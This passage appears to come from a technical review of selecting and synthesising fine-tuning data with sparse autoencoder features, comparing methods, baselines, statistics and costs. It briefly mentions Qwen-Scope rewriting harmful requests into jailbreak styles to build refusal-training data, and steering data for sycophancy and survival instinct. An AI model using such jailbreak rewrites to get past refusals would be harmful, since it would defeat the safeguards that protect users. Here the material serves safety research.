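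Jing and colleagues control which examples appear together in a batch. They group the mathematics problems into ten clusters by SAE activations, fill each batch of 128 from one cluster, and then swap some problems with a batch of similar difficulty from another cluster. Swapping 8 problems worked better than swapping none or 4. Swapping 16 or 32 gave lower accuracy and slower training than swapping 8, even though swapping 32 produced the most varied batches.

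The effect of batching is small and uncertain, however. Batching alone raised average accuracy from 49.5% to 49.8%. One of the six benchmarks, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the overall average by about 0.6 points. Without AIME24, the model trained with batching alone scored slightly lower than the ordinary one. Sorting the problems from easy to hard raised the average to 50.9%, and combining sorting with batching raised it to 52.5%.

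### Matching a target distribution

A developer who has examples of the model's intended task can use them to estimate how often each feature should appear, then weight the selection objective to match. Suppose each example fires just one feature, and $n_f$ is the number of selected examples that fire feature $f$. Maximising $\sum_f \log n_f$ within a fixed budget gives every feature the same number of examples. Maximising $\sum_f p_f \log n_f$, where $p_f$ is the feature's share of the target data, makes $n_f$ proportional to $p_f$. With a budget of 1,000 examples, a feature with a 50% share gets 500 and one with a 1% share gets 10. Replacing the logarithm with a square root would make $n_f$ proportional to $p_f^2$, which gives common features too many examples.

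*Matched Data, Better Models* (Das, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) presents Submodular Distribution Matching, a way to select data for models that learn from images and captions. The method estimates the distribution of SAE features in a target dataset, then selects a subset with a similar distribution. It scores the subset as a whole, whereas most filters for image-caption data score each pair separately. On DataComp-medium, a standard test of data filtering, it came within 1% of the best results using less than a fifth of the leading method's GPU time.

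Zhang and colleagues had mixed results when they tried the method on image classification. With 10% of the data, it beat random selection on NABirds (37.5% against 35.6%) and on the hardest group in Waterbirds (61.0% against 52.3%), but not on Stanford Cars (20.6% against 21.9%).

Ma and colleagues apply a simpler form of matching to instruction data in MONA, which they presented at NeurIPS 2025. They average each example's SAE activations over its tokens, then average the results over a few examples of the target task to get a prototype $z^{\mathrm{tgt}}$. They score every candidate by its generalised Jaccard similarity to the prototype and keep the highest scorers:

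$$\delta(z) = \frac{\sum_k \min(z_k,\, z^{\mathrm{tgt}}_k)}{\sum_k \max(z_k,\, z^{\mathrm{tgt}}_k)}$$

The score is 1 if the two vectors are identical and 0 if they share no active features.

Because MONA scores each example separately, the selected subset may not match the target's proportions. Suppose 60% of the target examples activate only a mathematics feature and 40% activate only a code feature, each with strength 1. The prototype is (0.6, 0.4). A mathematics example scores 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, and a code example scores 0.4/1.6, or 0.25. Every mathematics example ranks above every code example, so a small subset could contain no code. Giving each part of the target its own prototype and share of the budget would avoid this.

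Ma and colleagues tested MONA on five tasks, selecting 5% of OpenHermes-2.5, a set of about a million examples, for each task. The table gives scores averaged over the five tasks. BM25 is a standard keyword search method.

| Model | Random 5% | BM25 5% | MONA 5% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.69 | 54.46 | 55.75 | 54.23 |
| OLMo-7B | 26.26 | 31.99 | 32.42 | 32.62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.72 | 46.18 | 46.65 | 45.64 |

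MONA beat random selection by 3 to 6 points but beat keyword search by only 0.4 to 1.3. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing the target task, and the SAE added a little more. In a second pool, selecting 10% of the data worked worse than selecting 5%, perhaps because the extra examples were less relevant.

### Concentrating on the task's own features

*From Insight to Action* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) selects data for the features that most improve performance on a target task, rather than balancing features. Given a few hundred or more examples of the task, its method, IGDS, finds the features that fire on most of them, for instance 80%, at a particular token such as the last one in the prompt. Some of these features may reflect general patterns of language, so the researchers test each one by adding its contribution to the model's activations a second time and measuring whether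 the model does the task better. They keep the features that help most, add up their activations on each candidate example, and train on the top-scoring half of the pool.

On the mathematics test MATH-500, Gemma-2-2B solved 37.8% of the problems after training on this half, 32.2% after training on the whole pool and 29.2% after training on a random half. A model counts as solving a problem if at least one of eight attempts is right. IGDS also scored highest among the fine-tuned models in the other eight combinations of model and task, but usually by a small margin. On mathematics, it beat training on the whole pool by 0.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3 for Qwen3-8B. On summarisation, each model's scores were almost equal.

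These results count against diversity as a goal in itself. If a developer wants one skill and every example in the pool already involves it, strong examples of that skill can help more than unusual ones. ZIP, a diversity method that doesn't use an SAE, scored 5.4 points below random selection for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, although it beat random selection in six of the nine combinations. Shi and colleagues did not include SAE coverage as a baseline, so their results don't show how it would have done on these tasks. Scores on the trained task also don't show whether a model got worse at anything else.

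### Choosing an approach

The choice depends mainly on how well the developer knows the target task. For one narrow, well-defined task and a pool with plenty of relevant examples, concentration is a reasonable first choice, with a check for near-duplicates like the one in SAERL. If the target is a known mixture of tasks and a sample shows their proportions, matching the subset as a whole to that sample makes more sense. When the developer can't predict what users will ask, concave coverage is safer, with quality weights or local support to keep out noise.

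Safety training usually falls into the last group, even when developers have a large sample of real requests. A set of 1,000 prompts that matched ToxicChat, for example, would contain only about 73 toxic ones, and many rare kinds of harm would be missing. A developer could instead choose the harmful prompts by coverage, with several examples per feature, and match real traffic only for the harmless ones.

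## Writing new examples for missing features

A subset can cover only the features that fire somewhere in the pool it is selected from. If no example in the pool asks about cheating in exams, covering that subject requires writing new examples. A language model can write thousands of them, but if it is told only to write harmful questions, it will often repeat the same few subjects. Feature-guided synthesis gives the model a description of one missing feature at a time, then uses the SAE to check whether the new text makes that feature fire.

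### FAC Synthesis

Li, Wu and colleagues (ICML 2026) call their method FAC Synthesis, after the coverage score it is meant to raise. The method starts from an anchor dataset and a seed dataset of examples the developer already has.

1. Run both datasets through the model and its SAE, and list the target features that fire on each.
2. Subtract the seed list from the anchor list. The features that remain are missing.
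3. Describe each missing feature, using a language model's summary of the text that activates it most strongly.
4. Give a generator model the summary and some of that text, and have it write several candidates.
5. Measure the feature's activation on each candidate, and pick the one that fires it most strongly and the one that fires it most weakly.
6. Show the generator this pair as a demonstration, and have it write a second batch.
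7. Discard every new candidate on which the feature stays at or below the threshold, and keep the strongest of the rest.

With $\mathcal{S}$ for the seed dataset, the missing features are

$$F_{\text{miss}} = \big(F(\mathcal{A}) \setminus F(\mathcal{S})\big) \cap \mathcal{T}$$

Suppose the exam-cheating feature is missing, and four first-round candidates activate it at 0, 0.4, 2.1 and 3.5. The generator then receives the candidate at 3.5 as a strong example and the one at 0 as a weak example. If the second batch activates it at 0, 1.2, 2.8 and 4.1, three candidates exceed a threshold of 0, and the one at 4.1 ranks first.

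Li, Wu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the default generator. For toxicity detection, they found 214 missing features and kept 200 new examples, which appear to have activated 175 of those features at a threshold of 0. The corresponding figures were 312, 300 and 274 for reward modelling, and 2,004, 2,000 and 1,831 for instruction following. The generator therefore failed on 9% to 18% of its target features, even when given a demonstration.

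For toxicity detection, the generator writes a user query; for instruction following, an instruction and then an answer; and for reward modelling, a question with a better and a worse answer. The SAE check can't detect a bad answer or a wrong label. In one published reward-modelling example, both answers to a question about joining two strings in JavaScript are correct, although the generator was prompted to put a flaw in the worse one.

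### One step or two

The pair in steps 5 and 6 is meant to show the generator what the feature responds to, which a short summary may leave vague. Li, Wu and colleagues compared the full method with a one-step version that generates examples directly from the description. The table gives the share of missing features that fire above a threshold of 0 or 2.

| Task | One step, above 0 | Two steps, above 0 | One step, above 2 | Two steps, above 2 |
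|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 69.6% | 81.8% | 31.8% | 40.7% |
| Reward modelling | 76.6% | 87.8% | 38.1% | 42.0% |
| Instruction following | 85.2% | 91.4% | 47.4% | 52.9% |

The second step helps at both thresholds, though most of the missing toxicity features still don't reach an activation of 2. Some of the benefit may come from the extra round of attempts rather than from the pair. A one-step version with the same total number of attempts would separate the two effects. The comparison also measures only coverage, not whether the pair improves the trained model.

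### Qwen-Scope's version for safety data

*Qwen-Scope* uses a similar method to write safety data, but without the strong and weak pair. It first looks for safety-relevant features that never fire on a seed sample of existing safety data. If the budget allows, it can also target features that fire on only a few examples. Each target feature then goes through three stages.

To write the prompt, a language model turns the feature's description into a plain request, then rewrites that request in one or more jailbreak styles that keep the intent but change the wording.

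A language model writes a refusal for each prompt labelled harmful, sometimes with a safer alternative, and a normal, helpful answer for each prompt labelled benign.

**Check.** The prompt goes through Qwen3-8B and the SAE, and the example stays only if the target feature fires.

The resulting data covered 99.74% of the target features. At the same budget, sampling from the existing safety data and writing safety examples without feature guidance both left substantial gaps. Natural sampling raised coverage more slowly as the remaining targets became rarer.

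Coverage is nearly complete partly because the final stage rejects any example that doesn't activate its target feature, a filter the two comparison sets didn't have. The coverage figure mainly shows that the generator could eventually write a passing prompt for almost every feature. Long jailbreak prompts also make high coverage easier to reach, since longer texts activate more features. The Qwen team fine-tuned models on the data to test whether higher coverage also leads to better behaviour.

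### Results on four tasks

Li, Wu and colleagues compared FAC Synthesis with seven other ways to generate training data. Four of them, including Alpaca's method and Magpie, prompt a language model with few or no seed examples. The other three have a more explicit objective. Prismatic Synthesis, for instance, finds regions of a model's gradient space that contain few examples and generates more for them.

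| Task and measure | Without synthetic data | Best of the seven | FAC Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection, AUPRC | 38.97 | 58.83 (SynAlign) | 62.60 |
| Reward modelling, accuracy | 62.90 | 72.75 (Magpie) | 76.22 |
| Steering sycophancy, control rate | 16.67 | 21.33 (SynAlign) | 40.67 |
| Steering survival instinct, control rate | −2.00 | 23.33 (SAO) | 40.00 |
| Instruction following, win rate | 1.80 | 11.26 (SynAlign) | 20.27 |

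The control rate is the model's accuracy with the steering vector added minus its accuracy with the vector subtracted. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4-Turbo judges the model's answers to 805 instructions against its own, with a correction for answer length.

FAC Synthesis scores highest on every task, but some of its leads are less certain than others. On toxicity detection with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, it beats SynAlign, the runner-up, by 3.8 points, about the same as the standard deviation of either score (4.4 and 3.8). When the researchers trained only the final classification layer, FAC Synthesis had a similar lead over Prismatic Synthesis (49.12 to 45.43), but the standard deviations were below 1. SynAlign fell to 42.68, so the ranking of the other methods depends heavily on how the model is trained.

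The steering results rest on only three synthetic examples per method. One competing method's sycophancy score had a standard deviation of 43 points.

In reward modelling, FAC Synthesis raised the average score but lowered the reasoning score from 67.68 without synthetic data to 62.60, far below SynAlign's 75.84. Its largest improvements were on ordinary chat, from 67.04 to 94.41, and on safety, from 51.89 to 75.63.

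### Two thousand examples against 300,000

The title *Less is Enough* refers to a result on instruction following. Li, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on 2,000 synthetic examples and got an AlpacaEval win rate comparable to a model trained on 300,000 examples from MAGPIE. MAGPIE gives a chat model the start of a user's turn with no message, and the model writes the message.

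The scores for the 300,000 examples come from MAGPIE's original paper, not from a new run with the same training recipe. The comparison also doesn't show that MAGPIE needs 300,000 examples. With 2,000 examples and the shared recipe, it scored 5.98, but its score might level off at 20,000 or 50,000. Testing a few sizes between 2,000 and 300,000 would show how much data FAC Synthesis saves.

The figure of 2,000 also excludes the candidates that FAC Synthesis generates and discards. Fine-tuning on a smaller final set takes less compute, but the whole process has other steps that need compute, including training the SAE and describing its features.

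### More features or more examples

In another experiment, Li, Wu and colleagues wrote toxicity examples for 30%, 60%, 90% or 100% of the missing features. In one version they generated one example per feature, so the dataset grew with coverage. In the other they always used 200 examples, so at 30% each of the about 64 features had roughly three examples.

Performance rose with coverage in both versions. At a given level of coverage, increasing the dataset to 200 examples helped only slightly. These results are better evidence that coverage matters than the correlation of 0.95 across synthesis methods, because the generator, prompt type and dataset size stay the same.

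The researchers also report results for the other tasks:

| Share of missing features | Toxicity, AUPRC | Reward modelling, accuracy | Instruction following, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.60 | 68.64 | 9.39 |
| 60% | 46.62 | 71.64 | 16.72 |
| 100% | 49.12 | 74.76 | 20.27 |

The paper doesn't report whether these runs kept the number of examples fixed. If they didn't, the instruction-following results may partly reflect the dataset's growth from about 600 examples to 2,000.

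In toxicity detection, the score without synthetic data was 38.97, and the first 30% of the features brought 6.6 of the total gain of 10.2 points. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from adding any toxic queries of this kind, and the rest from covering more subjects. In instruction following, the first 30% of the features brought only about 40% of the gain.

The researchers also varied the number of examples per feature from one to five. Toxicity scores rose with each increase, but the score divided by $\log_{10}$ of the number of examples fell, so they conclude that returns diminish. That ratio is almost bound to fall, even when the score improves steadily and usefully. Going from 200 examples to 1,000 raises the logarithm from 2.3 to 3, so a score of 49 would have to reach 64 to keep the ratio constant.

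A second round of synthesis can also help. After the first round, the model scored 61.08 and 113 features were still missing. New examples written for these features fired 64% of them, and further training on the examples raised the score to 64.18. The paper reports no comparison with a second round of ordinary toxic queries, so the benefit of targeting the missing features is uncertain.

### Mathematics and code

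Preliminary tests on reasoning tasks gave much smaller gains. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.8% to 84.5% | 60.7% to 62.2% | 85.3% to 85.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 12.2%, no change | 6.9% to 8.4% | 10.7% to 11.5% |

The LiveCodeBench percentages are consistent with a test set of 131 problems, which would mean the three models solved zero, two and one more problems than before. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, they solved 10, 20 and 4 more. None of these gains is clearly larger than chance could produce.

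Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on processes spread over many layers, which an SAE for a single layer can't capture. Another possibility is that lack of variety in the training data causes few of these models' errors. A model that already solves 84% of GSM8K has probably seen most types of problem in it, in which case examples of unfamiliar types would fix few of the remaining errors.

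### How fair is the comparison?

Each of the seven competing methods had the same number of synthetic examples as FAC Synthesis, and the researchers trained and tested every model in the same way. They ran the original code for six of the methods and rebuilt the seventh from its published prompts. But they don't report using the same generator for every method, which could greatly affect the results.

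When FAC Synthesis replaced Llama with GPT-4o mini as the generator, its toxicity score fell from 49.12 to 44.90 at the default temperature (the setting that controls how random the generator's choices are). GPT-4o mini's data scored between 44.55 and 45.04 across the five temperatures tested. Prismatic Synthesis scored 45.43 with the same kind of training. Changing the generator was enough to remove FAC Synthesis's advantage, so a convincing comparison should use the same generator for every method.

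FAC Synthesis also has more information about the task than methods that start with few or no examples, because its prompts include fragments of real questions about robbery or drugs from the anchor dataset. The anchor data don't overlap with the test sets, so this isn't leakage, but the fragments might improve the results even without an SAE. One could test this by giving the same generator random fragments of toxic questions from the anchor dataset.

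The prompts suit the tests in other ways too. For toxicity detection, they specify short, casual queries with slang and small grammar mistakes, much like the user messages in ToxicChat. This may help explain why 200 synthetic examples beat the full human-annotated dataset, which scored 49.59. For instruction following, the prompt calls for detailed answers with headings and bullet points. AlpacaEval corrects for length, but not for any preference the judge may have for that format. The rubric for choosing relevant features even includes a note that AlpacaEval 2 favours direct answers.

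### Could relevance to the topic explain the gain?

Any set of varied, clearly toxic queries might work just as well. In the comparison with embedding clusters, examples for randomly chosen SAE features produced about half the gain that Li, Wu and colleagues got from examples for the missing target features. If the random version used the same prompt, which requires a toxic query whatever the feature, that half of the gain did not depend on which features were chosen.

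The other half comes from choosing features that are both relevant to toxicity and missing from the seed data. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't show which one matters. Writing examples for relevant features that the seed data already cover would separate the two effects. If those examples worked just as well, looking for gaps would be unnecessary.

Another useful control would leave out the SAE. The rubric GPT-4o mini used to judge relevance already lists kinds of harm, such as theft, drug crimes, hacking, harassment and self-harm. A developer could divide each into narrower subjects and ask the same generator for 200 queries spread evenly among them. The experiment with 30% to 100% of the features suggests that such breadth would help, but it doesn't show that SAE features provide it better than a written list would.

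*Qwen-Scope* comes closer to the right control because its unguided examples are also about safety. Fine-tuning on the feature-guided examples worked better than fine-tuning on the unguided ones, but the unguided generator had no detailed list of subjects to work through.

### When only the wording fires the feature

A feature may respond to a phrase that often accompanies a behaviour, rather than to the behaviour itself. The generator can then pass the SAE check by copying the phrase. With max pooling and a threshold of 0, a weak activation on one token is enough to pass.

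Li, Wu and colleagues publish an example of this kind. Feature 58883 responds to openings such as "Sure, I'd", and GPT-4o mini rated it relevant to sycophancy. In the synthetic example, an art historian states her views and asks the model to agree, "perhaps acting like you are saying Sure, I'd be happy to agree". That awkward phrase alone probably activates the feature. Another synthetic example, for survival instinct, repeats the insults "Now you're just talking nonsense" and "How incompetent are you?" from the feature's top fragments. It mentions shutting the model down, but only in the sense of silencing it in an argument.

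The strong and weak pair could make such copying more common. If only the candidates that contain "Sure, I'd" activate the feature, the generator learns from the pair to include those words. Coverage then rises, but the new examples may teach the model little about sycophancy.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how often wording alone can activate features that seem to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary passages. Depending on the combination, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. Some of these effects were small, but in the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the features showed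 a large effect.

For each of 248 features that passed this test, a language model described the pattern the feature seemed to detect and wrote two kinds of counterexample. Some were ordinary texts that activated the feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but no longer activated it. Every feature had counterexamples of both kinds, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". If the features used for GSM8K were similar, examples written to activate them might have taught the models to sound methodical without improving their mathematics.

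These results probably overstate the problem for concrete subjects. Reasoning can be expressed in almost any words, while a question about burglary usually has to mention houses, theft or getting caught. The test is also demanding, since the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. Still, the test's methods would work on synthetic training data.

One check is to have a language model paraphrase the example without the words on which the feature was most active, then measure the activation again. A burglary feature should still respond to "Whose house could I empty without anyone noticing?" The comparison should use the strength of the activation, because a feature that has nearly stopped responding would still count as firing at a threshold of 0. Ma and colleagues counted a paraphrase as a failure when the feature's activation fell below 5% of its original maximum.

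One way to test a feature is to put the words it fires on in a harmless sentence. The top fragments for feature 2039 include "rob" and "Chase Bank". If the feature fires just as strongly on "My uncle Rob works at Chase Bank", then firing alone is poor evidence that an example is about robbery, and a person or a separate language model should check the example's meaning.

The Qwen team's jailbreak rewrites already provide a partial paraphrase test, since they change a request's wording but keep its intent. But the final stage discards any rewrite that doesn't activate the feature, which removes the evidence that the feature depends on particular words. It may also discard useful training data, because a harmful request that the SAE misses could be one the model fails to refuse. Rewrites that keep the harmful meaning are therefore worth reviewing before they are deleted.

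## Setting up a fair comparison with other selection methods

Whether developers select examples by feature coverage or have a language model write them, the method has to produce a better model than a simpler method would. For selection, the simplest baseline is a random subset of the same size from the same pool. Drawing one takes almost no effort, and if the pool is varied, the subset will be quite varied too, because common topics appear in roughly their original proportions.

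A selection method is best compared with a random subset of the same size, because other comparisons can mislead. A subset can beat the full pool simply because it is smaller. When Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 random examples from Tulu 3, the model averaged 57.33 on their benchmarks, against 56.51 with all 939,000. Beating other selection methods doesn't prove much either if those methods are worse than random. Yang, Nie and colleagues include four other methods in their main comparison but no random subset.

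### How well random selection has done

Two studies from 2024 showed how hard random selection was to beat. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six methods on two large pools, OpenHermes-2.5 and the 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. Each method selected 10,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. For comparison, the researchers trained each model on five random draws of the same size. The table gives the range of average benchmark scores.

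| Pool and model | Five random draws | Six selection methods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2 | 57.04–59.26 | 54.02–59.58 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 | 51.64–54.01 | 47.59–53.45 |
| WildChat, Qwen2 | 58.52–59.55 | 53.81–60.50 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 | 52.79–54.35 | 51.15–54.59 |

Of the 24 results for selection methods, five were above the best random draw and ten were below the worst. If each method were equivalent to a sixth random draw, it would have a one-in-six chance of ranking first and the same chance of ranking last, so about four of the 24 results should fall at each end. The methods therefore ranked first about as often as expected by chance, but ranked last more often than expected.

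Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random selection. This adds little evidence, because their test seems to pool benchmarks with scores as far apart as 33 and 83, so only a very large improvement would be significant.

They conclude that diversity matters more than quality. When they divided OpenHermes into clusters and took the highest-scoring examples from each, most of the quality-based methods improved. But none of the eight clustered results beat the best random draw, and five were still below the worst. The clustering mostly restored variety that a random draw would already have had. If a coverage method beats a quality-based one, it may likewise do so because the quality-based subset was too narrow.

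Diddee and Ippolito (2024) found in *Chasing Random* that the ranking of methods changes with the dataset, the budget and the benchmark. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on subsets of four datasets in more than 60 configurations, with three random draws for comparison. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples, the Cherry method had the best AlpacaEval results with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Rankings on AlpacaEval were at best weakly related to rankings on IFEval. Only DEITA, which combines quality and complexity scores with a filter for similar examples, consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval.

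Diddee and Ippolito also drew random subsets from only the examples that no method had selected. Models trained on these subsets usually did worse than the others, so the methods find useful examples, though an ordinary random draw also contains some of them.

A year later, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a better result for one method in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from 5.8 million, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the selected examples.

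| Method | Average, pool of 200,000 | Average, pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Hardest text for the model to predict | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| IFD (instruction helps least in predicting the response) | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity to the task, NV-Embed embeddings | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Similarity to the task, GTR embeddings | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Similarity to the task, model's own activations (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |

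A larger pool contains more good examples but also more odd ones. Ten thousand examples are the top 5% of the smaller pool but the top 0.2% of the larger one. If a score rewards garbled text, the top 0.2% will contain more of it than the top 5%. The same risk applies to coverage methods.

RDS+ averages the model's last-layer activations over each example's tokens, then picks the examples most similar to samples of the target task. It therefore uses information about the task that random selection doesn't. When Ivison and colleagues selected one set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks, RDS+ scored 50.9 and balanced random selection scored 47.5. When they used ordinary WildChat conversations as the samples instead, RDS+ scored only 47.8. Using difficult user questions from the Arena Hard benchmark raised the score to 50.4, but with a newer pool and model, the same approach scored 67.3 while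 random selection scored about 74.7. These results are stronger evidence for matching data to a known task than for covering features in general.

Random selection is still a useful baseline for newer models. Cui and colleagues compared it with eight other methods on six models. ZIP, which had the best averages in the WildChat tests by Xia and colleagues, scored below random selection on all six. DEITA scored below random selection on three, while the tag-based MIG beat it on all six.

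### How large a difference has to be

IFEval, the main test that Yang, Nie and colleagues use, has 541 prompts. Its strictest score is the share of prompts on which the response obeys every instruction. If a model passes a share $p$ of all prompts of this kind, its score on $n$ of them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{541}} \approx 0.019$$

for a model near 25%, or about 1.9 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 2.6 points. To be significant at the 5% level, the difference must exceed about 5.2 points, or 28 prompts. IFEval also reports three other scores, but they come from the same responses, so leading on all four is not the same as winning four tests.

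In practice, both models answer the same 541 prompts, and many prompts are easy or hard for both. Paired testing takes advantage of this by looking only at the prompts where the models differ. If $b$ prompts are passed by the first model alone and $c$ by the second alone, the difference in scores is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

The two scores that Yang, Nie and colleagues report for what appears to be the same method, 26.80 and 24.21, correspond to 145 and 131 prompts. Whether this 2.6-point gap is significant depends on how many prompts both models passed:

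| Both pass | Only the first passes | Only the second passes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 110 | 96 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 45 | 31 | 1.61 |
| 120 | 25 | 11 | 1.10 |

The gap is only one standard error in the first row, which shows what independent results would look like, and more than two in the last row. Papers rarely publish per-prompt results, so readers usually can't run this test themselves.

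Paired testing can show that one trained model is better than another, but not that the method behind it is better, because a new random draw or training run would produce a different model. In the study by Xia and colleagues, every model answered the same IFEval prompts, yet the highest and lowest strict scores among the five random draws were 4.4 to 5.4 points apart. The scores' standard deviation averaged about 1.9 points. With that much noise, each method needs about eight runs for a true difference of 2 points to be twice its standard error.

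### Controls for a test of feature coverage

Even a difference that isn't noise can have causes other than coverage. Each of these controls addresses a different one:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Several random draws | The random baseline was unlucky |
| Several training seeds | One training run went unusually well or badly |
| Random draws matched for length | Longer examples train better models |
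| Equal training tokens and steps | One model had more training |
| Embeddings with the same greedy objective | Any measure of variety would do |
| Shuffled or untrained features | The learned features contribute nothing |
| A deliberately low-coverage subset | Coverage makes no difference |
| Tests of behaviours that are rare in the pool | Average scores hide the effect |

A single random draw can distort a comparison. In Cui and colleagues' main results for Qwen3-8B-Base, the random baseline scored 66.74 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while all the other 50,000-example subsets scored between 77.5 and 78.3. A score of 78 would have raised the baseline's overall average by almost a point.

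Extra training seeds don't replace extra random draws of the data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports both kinds of variation for random samples of web text. At the smaller of two scales, the standard deviation was 0.26 points across draws and 0.41 across seeds. At the larger scale, it was 0.45 across draws and 0.09 across seeds.

A deterministic method selects the same subset every time, but that subset can still perform well by chance. Running the method on several random halves of the pool would show how much its results vary.

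Example length could plausibly explain the gains from feature-coverage selection, because longer examples activate more features. Xia and colleagues selected examples by token length within clusters. On Llama 3, this beat all six methods and every random draw in both pools, but on Qwen2 it was no better than random.

Cui and colleagues controlled for length by giving random selection the same length quotas as their own method. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the random baseline averaged 56.64 over three seeds with the quotas and 55.54 in a single run without them. A random baseline without matched lengths may therefore make a coverage method look about a point better than it is.

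They also compared their method with MIG at an equal budget of 123.73 million supervised tokens (the tokens the model learns to produce), but the number of training steps could still differ. Matching the length distributions first makes it easier to keep tokens, steps and passes through the data equal together.

Comparisons between data budgets also need to account for the amount of training. Yang, Nie and colleagues trained for 15 passes on 1,000 or 3,000 examples but for 5 passes on 5,000. Counting repeats, that is 45,000 example presentations at the 3,000 budget and 25,000 at the 5,000 budget, so a lower score at 5,000 doesn't show that the extra examples were harmful.

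**The role of the SAE.** Li, Yu and colleagues compared their greedy selection of safety prompts with k-means, which groups embeddings into clusters and picks representative examples. They note that the two methods have different objectives. The k-means version also doesn't focus on safety or divide prompts by length, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

For a closer comparison, the researchers could divide the embeddings into several thousand clusters and treat the 50 or so nearest each prompt as its "features". They could then choose safety-related clusters by the same log-odds score and run the same greedy algorithm. If this worked as well as the SAE, the benefit would come from the objective rather than the SAE's features.

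A more basic check is to shuffle the feature lists among examples of similar length, which preserves how often each feature fires but breaks its connection with the text. Greedy selection on the shuffled lists should do no better than a length-matched random draw. If it beats an ordinary random draw by as much as the real method does, the features aren't responsible for the real method's gain.

An untrained SAE, with random weights, is a harder baseline. Similar activation vectors still tend to activate the same random directions, so its features retain some information about which examples are alike. The log-odds score needs only firing rates, so it can use these features even though nobody could describe them in words. Training the SAE is justified only if the trained version does better than this baseline. Cui and colleagues tested their hierarchy by shuffling the links between broad and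 detailed features, but they kept the trained features.

If coverage improves training, deliberately lowering it should make training worse. Li, Yu and colleagues tested this with a subset of 1,200 prompts chosen to minimise coverage. Such a subset must also be matched for length, since choosing very short prompts is the easiest way to cover few features. Testing several levels of coverage at the same length and quality would give stronger evidence than testing only the two extremes.

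Selecting data by coverage should help most with rare topics that a random draw misses, but a general benchmark may have no prompts on them. For a better test, people would first list topics without consulting the SAE, because choosing them from the SAE's own features would favour the method. They would then find which of those topics are rare in the pool. Each safety topic needs both harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, because a model could pass a test of only harmful prompts by refusing everything.

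### What selection costs

Cui and colleagues timed four methods selecting 50,000 examples from Tulu 3 on a single GPU:

| Method | Total time | Embedding | Tagging | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MSAE | 7h 22m | 3h 13m | None | 4h 2m |
| DEITA | 11h 38m | 3h 47m | None | 7h 40m |
| #InsTag | 28h 28m | None | 28h 28m | None |
| MIG | 36h 34m | None | 28h 28m | 7h 40m |

Tagging makes #InsTag and MIG slow. DEITA takes 4 hours and 16 minutes longer than H-MSAE, but 3 hours and 38 minutes of that is spent on DEITA's extra complexity scores, so most of H-MSAE's speed advantage does not come from the SAE.

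For safety prompts, Li, Yu and colleagues measured 10.7 milliseconds per example for SAE selection and 15.5 for k-means on embeddings. On a pool of 19,000 prompts, SAE selection would take about 3.4 minutes and k-means about 4.9, a difference too small to decide between them.

Random selection avoids nearly all of these costs, and a developer could spend the savings on more training. Ivison and colleagues estimate that a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to process a token and $6N$ to train on one. Running a pool of $P$ examples through the model once therefore costs as much as training for $E$ passes on

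$$\frac{2N \cdot P}{6N \cdot E} = \frac{P}{3E}$$

examples of similar length. For Tulu 3 and three passes, that is about 104,000 examples. At equal compute, the random baseline for a 50,000-example subset could have about 154,000 examples. In their own tests on 5.8 million examples, RDS+ repaid its cost only when it selected roughly 326,000 or more.

On small datasets, selection can cost more than training on all the data. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that fine-tuning on all of Alpaca costs $15.60 in rented computing, while selecting a subset costs $33.80 with DEITA and $111.15 with Cherry. A developer can recover the expense by reusing the scores for several subsets or models.

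Training a new SAE can take far more computation than fine-tuning. Yang, Nie and colleagues needed activations for 10 billion tokens. By the operation counts that Ivison and colleagues use, computing those activations once takes at least 12 times as much computation as fine-tuning Llama 2 13B for three passes over all of Alpaca. Cui and colleagues needed only 5 minutes and 18 seconds to train their SAE and encode the pool, because their SAE takes one embedding per conversation.

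Reusing a public SAE avoids the compute needed to train one. Li, Yu and colleagues trained a public SAE further on safety text, and the data selected with it gave a slightly better overall result on one model and a worse one on the other. They therefore consider the public version sufficient.

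## Results for instruction following

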